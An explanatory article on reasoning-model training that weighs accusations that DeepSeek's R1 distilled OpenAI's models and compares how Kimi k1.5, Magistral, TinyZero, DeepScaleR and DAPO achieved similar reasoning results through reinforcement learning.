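A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, combines distillation with RL. In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy self-distillation trains the model on its own attempts, as RL does, but gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this can match RL's results with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power.

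## Whether R1 depended on OpenAI's models

The cheap models trained on R1's outputs depended on a model that somebody else had paid to develop. Within days of R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's models in the same way. If R1 learned to reason by imitating o1, its low cost shows only that copying a reasoning model is cheap, and OpenAI still made the expensive discovery. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, a second company found a working method within months of o1's announcement, or perhaps earlier.

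The accusation covers several kinds of help, which would matter to very different degrees. Fine-tuning R1 on o1's chains of thought would have directly taught it to reason. Fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's replies to everyday requests would have taught it mostly tone and helpfulness, since GPT-4o was poor at competition mathematics. Any model trained on recent web pages has also learned from some of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not its developers intended it.

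### The accusation in early 2025

The first detailed claim came nine days after the release. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data the previous fall through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets outside software use its models. The timing is suggestive because OpenAI released o1-preview that September and DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview in November. But Bloomberg's unnamed sources did not say which models the data came from or what anyone did with it.

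David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, but did not describe the evidence. OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". It also told the Financial Times that it had found evidence but, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*, OpenAI provided no proof.

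Two days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that a portion of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models. The sentence cites no evidence. They wrote that DeepSeek had caught up so fast because reasoning training was new, so large gains were still available for little computing power. They did not include copying in that explanation.

In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) announced that a bipartisan investigation had concluded that DeepSeek "likely" used unlawful distillation. Much of the evidence was OpenAI's own account. CyberScoop traces the central claim to a letter from an unnamed OpenAI executive, who said an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". Industry leaders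 also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases to buy "dozens" of accounts with American AI companies.

In the passage Calcalist quotes, the outputs "can be used" for distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The phrase "reasoning outputs" could mean o1's hidden chains of thought or just its answers to reasoning questions.

OpenAI also claims that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading, according to Claims Journal. That would have helped DeepSeek, but grading doesn't show a model how to solve a problem. DeepSeek says V3 did the grading in R1's training wherever a fixed rule could not. DeepSeek did use GPT-4 as a judge in at least one of its published benchmark evaluations, Arena-Hard, so some grading by an OpenAI model is not in dispute.

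### What there was to copy

Because OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, an ordinary customer could not have bought them in bulk.

o1's answers alone were still useful for training. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. So Chinese researchers were openly training on o1's outputs two months before R1 came out. But R1 writes thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections before it answers, and a finished answer leaves most of that out. To copy this reasoning from o1, DeepSeek would have needed to get past OpenAI's protections or have another model reconstruct what was missing.

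R1-Zero is harder for the accusers to explain than R1. By DeepSeek's account, its training had no fine-tuning stage that could have included o1's solutions. Its AIME score also started at only 15.6%, whereas R1's cold start raised V3's score to 59.0% before any RL. If R1-Zero had secretly had similar help from o1, its score should have started much higher.

The finished R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so any copied examples in the later training stages could have added little to its performance in competition mathematics. They could have added much more in programming and general conversation, where R1 improved greatly on R1-Zero.

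This argument relies on DeepSeek's own account of how it trained R1-Zero. Outsiders can download the model, but they could not observe its training. However, its mixing of Chinese and English looks more like a result of training that rewarded correct answers than of imitating o1, whose published chains of thought were readable.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3, R1's base model, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training). It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that V3 may have indirectly picked up knowledge from them.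 DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add any such text during the "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training.

The admission matters because RL needs a base model that already gets some answers right. Science News raises the possibility that V3 was good at producing correct answers partly because it had trained on other models' outputs. In that case, R1 would have benefited from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek never deliberately copied their answers.

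OpenAI's models probably made only a limited contribution to R1, though. V3's pre-training text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the OpenAI-generated answers in it came from GPT-4 and similar models. These answers might have given V3 a better start, but GPT-4o scored only 9.3% on AIME 2024, so imitating them cannot explain R1-Zero's 77.9%. The advantage also wasn't unique to DeepSeek, since most developers train on the same web.

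The denial also leaves out part of R1's fine-tuning data. As Scientific American reports it, DeepSeek was talking about reasoning examples, but the data also included about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. If OpenAI's models generated some of those, OpenAI would have a fair complaint, but that would explain little about how R1 learned mathematics.

### A test on a model older than o1

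DeepSeek also offered an experiment in its defense. If RL with an answer check worked only because base models had already been trained on reasoning models' chains of thought, it should fail on a base model from before o1. It succeeded on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released a month before the o1 announcement. DeepSeek's RL-trained version, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, averaged 22.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. The RL-trained model also did better on the 2025 exam, which the base model could not have memorized because it was released six months before the exam took place.

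The experiment shows that this kind of RL does not need a base model that has seen o1's outputs. DeepSeek's description could also mean that it ran the experiment before o1 came out, though it gives no date. If so, that would be strong evidence that DeepSeek was already working on the method independently.

Qwen2-Math-7B could have trained on GPT-4's answers, which had been on the web for more than a year, so the test rules out help from o1 but not from OpenAI's earlier models. DeepSeek doesn't report the base model's score before RL, only the score of Alibaba's fine-tuned version, so the comparison doesn't isolate what RL added. The model also scored far below R1-Zero after RL. A small model's success without o1 makes it more plausible that a large one could succeed without it too, but doesn't show what data DeepSeek used for R1.

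Outside researchers mostly found DeepSeek's answer credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the paper's reviewers, could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe was probably good enough without them. Some of those replications used no OpenAI data, and their results do not depend on trusting DeepSeek.

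The critical review behind *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults DeepSeek for being opaque about its training data, and that objection still stands. Nobody outside the company can confirm DeepSeek's denial without the data, and even with it, an example written by GPT-4o may look much like one written by V3.

On the public evidence, R1's mathematical ability most likely came from RL on a strong base model and did not require o1. V3 probably benefited from text on the web that OpenAI's models had generated, though nobody has measured how much. DeepSeek may well have also bought or extracted OpenAI's outputs for other parts of its training.

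### Accusations about later models

OpenAI's next public complaint, a February 2026 memo to the same House committee, was mainly about R1's successors. In it, OpenAI described DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that masked where the requests came from. DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. Another claim, that DeepSeek had taken data from Google's Gemini models, surfaced after the company updated R1 in mid-2025, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Neither claim is evidence about the original R1, released in January 2025.

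Some in Washington, however, were increasingly treating the original accusation as fact. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded to the memo by saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In testimony to the committee that April, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the "first highly publicized distillation attack". He added that DeepSeek had itself described using "external data" to improve R1. If he meant the examples used to fine-tune R1, DeepSeek was not admitting to distilling OpenAI's models, because its paper attributes those examples to DeepSeek's own models and human annotators.

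The US government made its most detailed accusation on September 8, 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the companies used proxy services to get around regional restrictions.

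Most of the advisory's details concern models that came out after R1. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax distilled several Claude and Gemini models for its M2 in late 2025. Even if true, these claims would not show whether R1 depended on OpenAI's models.

The agencies also accuse DeepSeek of using distilled data for R1 and V3, but the details fit the original R1 badly. The twelve source models they list do not include o1. Nine came out after R1, and two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also came out after the period the agencies give, "late 2024 and mid-2025". Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini" (presumably GPT-4o mini) could have contributed to the January model. The list makes more sense if it covers the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025.

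The skills listed are also mostly the wrong ones. They include legal work, creative writing, coaching and agentic functions, but not mathematics or contest programming. The agencies do list math among the skills that Moonshot distilled. The passage on DeepSeek cites only the company's own V3 report. The agencies may have secret evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the sharpest line in the advisory. But including that data would change the figure little. R1's large fine-tuning set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $260,000 at o1's price of $60 per million, or less than 5% of the quoted figure. If DeepSeek did copy, it would have saved mainly on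 research.

Before the advisory, at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reported. According to a US official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

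The same official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

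## How other labs reached the same kind of model

Whatever DeepSeek owed to OpenAI's models, it was one of several companies close behind o1. On January 20, 2025, the day R1 came out, Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose mathematics scores nearly matched R1's. Alibaba and Google had already released reasoning models. R1 cannot have led to any of these, but its paper clearly helped some later labs, including Mistral in France.

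### Kimi k1.5

The blogger morluto describes Moonshot's k1.5 as "largely overshadowed" by R1. Moonshot kept the model's parameters private, which probably contributed, but it explained the training at length. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a system that learns mainly from whether its final answers are right, with no value model, process reward model or Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek's paper appeared within days of Moonshot's, so neither company could have taken these choices from the other's paper.

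Moonshot argued that a model with a long enough context can search for a solution within a single chain of thought, without a separate search program, and that a longer chain allows more search. Moonshot therefore trained k1.5 with a context of 128,000 tokens, about twice R1-Zero's final limit, and found that scores kept rising as responses got longer.

Moonshot also objected to value models for a reason that, unlike DeepSeek's, would apply even to a perfect one. If a chain of thought can continue with either a correct step or a faulty one, a perfect value model would rate the faulty step lower, and training would discourage it. But a reasoning model has to learn to recover from faulty steps, and it can't practice that if it never makes any.

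Training normally waits for every rollout in a batch, so one 100,000-token attempt can leave many chips idle. Moonshot dealt with this by using partial rollouts. Each attempt gets a fixed number of tokens per iteration, and if it runs out, the program saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next iteration. With a budget of 25,000 tokens, for example, the long attempt would take four iterations, while shorter ones finish and receive their rewards sooner. The drawback is that slightly different versions of the model write different parts of the same attempt.

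k1.5 resembles R1 more than R1-Zero, because it imitated some long chains of thought before RL. Moonshot produced this small warm-up set by prompting a model to plan, check its work and try alternatives. It does not name the model.

### How k1.5's updates differ from GRPO

Moonshot's algorithm is a form of online policy mirror descent. In each iteration it freezes a copy of the model, π_old, and looks for the model π that maximizes

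average reward − τ × KL(π, π_old),

where τ sets the penalty for moving away from the copy. This problem has an exact solution, which is to multiply the probability of every possible rollout by exp(r/τ) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, the ideal model satisfies

τ ln(π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)) = rᵢ − τ ln Z,

where Z is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute Z exactly, since it is a sum over every text the model could write. Moonshot replaced τ ln Z with r̄, the average reward of the rollouts it had sampled for the question, and trained the model to shrink the squared difference between the two sides:

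loss = average of (rᵢ − r̄ − τ ln(π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)))².

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, r̄ is 0.25. With τ = 1, the term for a correct rollout reaches zero when that rollout has become e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 times as likely, and the term for a wrong rollout reaches zero when that rollout has become e^-0.25 ≈ 0.78 times as likely.

At the start of an iteration the two models are identical and the logarithm is zero, so the loss pushes each rollout's probability up or down in proportion to rᵢ − r̄. This is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The difference matters most on hard questions. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with 0.94 in Moonshot's algorithm. With four correct rollouts, each gets 1.73 in GRPO and 0.75 in Moonshot's algorithm. Moonshot's algorithm also has no clipping. The model can move any distance from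 where it started the iteration, but the squared term penalizes it more strongly the further it moves.

Learning from failed attempts mattered. The Kimi Team's algorithm needed fewer samples to make the same progress as ReST, an older method that trains only on successful attempts.

Moonshot also put a price on length, which DeepSeek had not done. It considered k1.5's growing answers a case of overthinking, and added a length term to the reward. For a rollout of length Lᵢ, it calculates

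λᵢ = 0.5 − (Lᵢ − L_min) / (L_max − L_min),

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct rollout receives λᵢ, and a wrong one receives λᵢ or zero, whichever is smaller. If lengths run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct answer earns +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, nothing at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong answer never gains from being short. (A further constant sets how much this term counts against correctness.) The term slowed learning early on, so Moonshot ran the first part of training without it.

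### Choosing questions and checking answers

Moonshot was stricter than DeepSeek about which questions to use. Both excluded proofs, but Moonshot also excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It then had a model guess the answers to the remaining general questions without any reasoning, and discarded a question if any of eight guesses was right. Even random guessing would get a four-option question discarded about 90% of the time.

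To estimate difficulty, Moonshot had the fine-tuned model attempt each question ten times. It moved from easier questions to harder ones during training, and sampled each question with a probability proportional to the model's failure rate on it. A question the model solved 20% of the time came up four times as often as one it solved 80% of the time.

Moonshot checked mathematics answers with a learned model, since fixed rules can miss that a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2) are the same. It trained two versions on about 800,000 examples each. One gave a score right away and was correct in about 84% of spot checks. The other wrote out its reasoning first and was correct in 98.5%, so Moonshot used that one. DeepSeek had avoided using a neural network in the reward for R1-Zero. But Moonshot's checker only compares an answer with the reference answer, so the model in training has much less to exploit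 than with a scorer that judges the reasoning.

k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% and 97.3% for R1. The AIME gap is less than one problem. It also reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces and scored 74.9% on MathVista, a set of math questions with images, which R1 cannot read. Moonshot then trained a version for short answers, partly with a second round of RL under a tighter length limit. That version scored 60.8% on AIME with an average of about 3,300 tokens.

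The two companies used different update rules, questions and answer checks, yet their models scored within a few points of each other in mathematics. That makes it unlikely that GRPO, or any other single detail of DeepSeek's method, explains the results. Both companies started with a strong model, rewarded correct answers, and let the model write at length.

### Magistral

Mistral released its first reasoning models in June 2025, almost five months after R1's paper came out. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2025) credit that paper with "crucial insights" into the recipe. They trained their main model, Magistral Medium, from Mistral Medium 3, an ordinary chat model, using RL alone and no other model's chains of thought. Jason Rute, one of the core contributors, had guessed on the day of o1's announcement that it resembled programs combining search with RL, but Magistral uses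 no search.

Mistral kept GRPO when it trained Magistral but changed most of its parts. It removed the KL penalty, because the model drifts far from its reference copy anyway and running the copy takes computing power. Wang and colleagues count four networks that PPO keeps in memory when it trains a chat model: the model in training, the reference copy, a reward model and a value model. Magistral's training needed only the first of these.

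Mistral also threw out groups whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. It divided the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token in a long wrong answer counted as much as one in a short wrong answer. Like Moonshot, it subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation, though it then rescaled the advantages across a larger batch. Rastogi and colleagues compared this rescaling with GRPO's usual scaling and with no scaling, and found no significant difference in the results.

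With the standard upper clipping limit, an ε of 0.2, one set of rollouts can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to write. Following the open project DAPO, Mistral raised the upper limit to between 0.26 and 0.28 to give unlikely steps more of a chance. DeepSeek used a far looser limit of 10 for R1.

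When training Magistral, Mistral gave each response 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer, and another 0.1 if the question, reasoning and reply were all in the same language. It subtracted up to 0.1 from responses near the maximum length. Mistral also tried giving programs partial credit for the share of tests they passed. Training then discarded only a third as much data, but the model scored two points lower on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because partial credit also rewards wrong programs.

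Much of the work went into selecting the training problems. Mistral began with 699,000 math problems and kept 38,000. It also used 35,000 programming problems. An older Mistral model first attempted each math problem 16 times, and the team removed the problems it never solved or solved too easily. This filter alone would have thrown out many good hard problems, so the team trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining ones and used it to grade the whole collection again. The team also dropped problems where most attempts agreed on an answer different from the official one, since the official answer was then probably wrong.

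| Benchmark | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 21.2% | 64.9% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 59.4% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 28.9% | 47.1% |

Magistral Medium gained 47 points on AIME 2024 and finished about four points below R1-Zero. Unlike R1-Zero, it did not get worse at following instructions, probably because it started as a chat model. Its score on MMMU-Pro Vision, which presents questions as images, rose by 12 points, although the RL used only text.

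Mistral Medium 3 dates from 2025, when the web already contained some of R1's chains of thought. Mistral has not published its pre-training data, so the model may have been trained on some of that text. Its low starting score suggests that any such text had little effect by itself.

Mistral's smaller model, Magistral Small, has 24 billion parameters. Mistral trained it three ways and released the version that combined distillation from Magistral Medium with RL.

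| Benchmark | Distillation | RL alone | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 55.6% | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.4% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 52.2% | 46.4% | 55.8% |

Rastogi and colleagues say these results contradict DeepSeek, whose 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME with RL alone and 72.6% with distillation. The results do show that RL can work well at this size. But Mistral's teacher was weaker than R1, which narrows the gap between the two methods by lowering the distillation score. A 24-billion-parameter checkpoint that Mistral used in a related experiment also scored 32.2% before RL, a high starting point for a model of that size.

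### From o1-preview to mid-2025

The table counts the days from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

| Model | Lab | Release | Days | What is known of the method | Could R1 have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Sept. 12, 2024 | 0 | RL on chains of thought, details secret | No |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Nov. 20, 2024 | 69 | Not explained at release | No, it came first |
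| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Nov. 27, 2024 | 76 | Little | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Dec. 19, 2024 | 98 | Trained to write out its thinking, no recipe | No |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Jan. 20, 2025 | 130 | Published in detail | – |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | Jan. 20, 2025 | 130 | Warm-up examples, then RL on final answers | No, though R1-Lite's outputs were available |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb. 17, 2025 | 158 | RL, no recipe | Possibly, but it had only 28 days |
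| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Feb. 24, 2025 | 165 | RL, no recipe | Possibly in details |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | March 6, 2025 | 175 | RL in two stages | Possibly |
| Magistral | Mistral | June 10, 2025 | 271 | Published in detail | Yes, through the paper |

Google's model is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that R1 was a singular breakthrough. Patel and colleagues judged it about as good as R1 and noted that it was cheaper and had come out a month earlier, though Google had published only three benchmark scores. The model attracted little attention. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model* that it had miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

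Anthropic also discovered the basic method without R1. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, nine days after R1's release, that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others had found that RL on chains of thought greatly improves models' performance in mathematics and programming. He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 essentially a replication of o1. Amodei had reasons to play R1 down, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but the dates support him on this point.

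Like Patel and colleagues, Amodei thought several labs with strong pre-trained models could catch up quickly because RL for reasoning was new and still cheap to improve. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass as spending rose. Patel and colleagues likewise predicted that matching a rival's model would take longer in the future.

### Three meanings of "replication"

People have used "replication" to mean independent discovery, following a published recipe, or training on another model's outputs. Each implies something very different about how hard reasoning models are to make.

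The best-documented case of independent discovery is k1.5, since Moonshot published its method at the same time as DeepSeek. R1-Lite, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were released before R1's paper, so they could not have drawn on it either. But all of these models came after o1, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called Alibaba's model "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work. OpenAI had told every competitor that RL on chains of thought worked and kept improving with more computing power. That may have been the most valuable information, because a lab that knows a method exists can keep going after failures that might otherwise have ended the project.

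Magistral is the clear example of following a published recipe. MiniMax, a Chinese company that released its M1 model that same month, also used GRPO-style training and published its training cost. QwQ-32B is harder to classify. According to *Compact Reasoning*, Alibaba first rewarded correct math answers and working code, then added a general reward model for instruction-following and human preferences, roughly the order DeepSeek used for R1. Alibaba (2025) presented the result as evidence that RL works on a strong base model and compared it directly with R1. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025) found it close to R1 but behind Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alibaba already had a reasoning model in November, so it may have taken some refinements or nothing at all from R1's paper.

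Sky-T1, s1 and DeepSeek's own small models learned to reason by training on another model's outputs. R1-Lite, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all showed users their chains of thought in 2024, although Amodei thought R1 was the first model to do so. Any lab could therefore have collected such text before R1's release in January. Moonshot could have done so for its warm-up set, but there is no evidence that it did.

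A lab can also combine these routes. In a side experiment, Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million solutions written by R1, mostly in mathematics and code, and then ran RL on their hardest problems. RL raised the model's AIME 2025 score by more than 10 points, and the final model matched R1 in mathematics and programming. If Mistral had released that model without explaining its training, readers could not have told from its scores how much of its ability came from R1.

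## Open replications, from a $30 puzzle run to DAPO

The companies behind Kimi k1.5 and Magistral had their own base models and large clusters. University groups and open-source developers had R1's parameters and DeepSeek's paper, but not the training code or data. Several of them tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning (RL) in public. The first result came four days after R1's release, when a small model learned to solve a number puzzle in training that cost less than $30. By the end of March 2025, two groups had matched the score DeepSeek got by running RL on a 32-billion-parameter model.

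### TinyZero

In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a small scale. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, a puzzle from the television game show of that name. The player combines a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 8, 25 and 50 and a target of 99, one solution is 50 + 25 + 3 × 8. The puzzle suits an outcome reward because a program can evaluate the formula and compare the result with the target, so nobody has to supply a solution.

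Pan and colleagues report that the model developed search and self-verification during RL. On the puzzle above, it might write "50 + 25 + 8 + 3 is 86, too small" and then try a multiplication instead of stopping at the first formula. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters failed to learn these behaviors from the same training, much as DeepSeek's early runs on weak base models had.

The 3-billion-parameter run needed two Nvidia A100 chips. At about $1.20 per chip-hour, $30 pays for roughly half a day on both. The instructions also mention a "critic", another name for a value model, so the run apparently used PPO rather than DeepSeek's GRPO.

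In *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, The Independent reported that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have replicated R1. Pan's actual claim, "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game", was much narrower because it covered only that game. A puzzle with four numbers has at most 7,680 possible formulas (24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets), and an ordinary program can try them all in well under a second. TinyZero's model learned to search this very small space, and nothing suggests that it could do competition mathematics. The R1-Zero run used about 4,000 times as much chip time, on a model with more than 200 times as many parameters.

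I still count TinyZero as a real replication, but only of the basic training loop. Anyone with a rented machine could now watch a model learn overnight to check its work.

### DeepScaleR

A second Berkeley project tested what RL could add to a model that had already learned to reason from R1. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScaleR*, started from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They collected about 40,000 competition problems, used a Gemini model to extract the answers from published solutions, and removed duplicates and any problem that a simple program could not grade. They then trained the model using GRPO with a plain outcome reward.

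Luo and colleagues estimated that copying R1's RL directly, with about 8,000 steps and room for at least 32,000 tokens per attempt, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a model this small. To reduce the compute needed, they started with a short length limit and raised it twice. The model card, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, lists the stages.

| Length limit | Steps | Rollouts per step | Chips | AIME 2024 |
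|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0 to 1,040 | 1,024 | 8 | 22.9% to 33% |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,040 to 1,520 | 2,048 | 32 | 33% to 38% |
| 24,000 tokens | from 1,520 | 2,048 | 32 | 38% to 43% |

The card lists 43% as the score at the end of the second stage but 38% at the start of the third, so the 43% looks like an error. The model's normal score before RL was 28.8%, but it started at 22.9% here, presumably because the first limit cut off many of its answers.

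An attempt that hits the token limit gets no reward, so the first stage taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens before later stages let it think for longer. Short attempts also take much less compute to generate, and most of the roughly 1,500 training steps happened while attempts were short. NVIDIA later built the same recipe into its own training software and says the staged limits also help control the few very long rollouts.

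The run took 3,800 A100-hours and cost about $4,500. The final score was 43.1%, which Luo and colleagues present as better than o1-preview. They list o1-preview at 40.0%, but OpenAI reported 44.6% in its own post. With either figure, a model that fits on a laptop had come very close to OpenAI's first public reasoning model on this exam, about five months after o1-preview's release.

About two thirds of that score came from R1 before the RL began, so the $4,500 paid for only the last 14 points.

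### Where plain GRPO fell short

Neither project tested DeepSeek's central claim at a serious scale. DeepSeek had run RL on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model anyone could download, and reported 47.0% on AIME 2024. Outsiders could therefore start from the same model and compare their scores directly with DeepSeek's.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried this with researchers from Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Their first run, with plain GRPO, reached only 30%. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that other groups were having similar trouble and suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical details. The team then raised the score to 50% with a series of changes, two of which gave DAPO its full name, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization.

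| Training method | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| + looser upper clipping | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41% | 3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% | 1 |
| + replace uninformative questions | 50% | 8 |

The table splits DAPO's change to the handling of over-long answers into two parts. DAPO gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and an answer cut off at the length limit counts as wrong. The reasoning in such an answer may have been sound, so the penalty can train the model to avoid good reasoning. Leaving these answers out of the update removed this noise and added six points. Yu and colleagues then replaced the sudden cutoff with a gradual penalty, so that the model can learn that it is writing too much before it loses all credit. The penalty starts at 16,384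 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

**Looser upper clipping.** In the plain GRPO run, the model's entropy quickly fell too low. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. As entropy fell, the attempts at some questions became almost identical, which left GRPO little to learn from because it learns by comparing attempts that differ.

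The clipping limit was partly responsible for the entropy collapse, since it holds back unlikely tokens the most. With the standard ε of 0.2, a token that starts at 1% probability needs at least 22 rounds of rollouts to reach 50%. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, which cuts the minimum to 16 rounds. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens down to zero. The change raised the score by two points, and entropy stopped collapsing.

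DAPO uses a **token-level loss**, which drops GRPO's division by each attempt's length and gives every token the same weight. If one attempt has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, the long one gets 90% of the weight instead of half. This matters because very long attempts often contained gibberish and repetition, which plain GRPO hardly penalized. The change added only one point on AIME, but Yu and colleagues kept it because training was more stable and answers lengthened at a healthier rate.

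**Dynamic sampling** replaces questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong. These questions have no effect in GRPO, and they became more common as the model improved. If 200 of the 512 questions in a batch are like this, the update uses only the other 312 and is noisier. DAPO keeps drawing new questions until all 512 have at least one right and one wrong attempt. This was the last change, and it gave the largest gain, eight points. The extra generation added little time, because a batch has to wait for its longest attempts anyway, and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score.

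These gains depend on the order in which Yu and colleagues made the changes. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so I would not read much into any single gain of one to three points. But the 20-point total is larger than the 17-point gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's result, so ordinary-looking choices about batches and length limits can determine whether this kind of RL seems to work.

The team also rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without mistakes. One problem originally asked for the smallest possible x, which was 11 − 2√6. The new version gives the answer's form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. ByteDance released the finished set of 17,000 problems along with the code.

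### The same result with plain PPO

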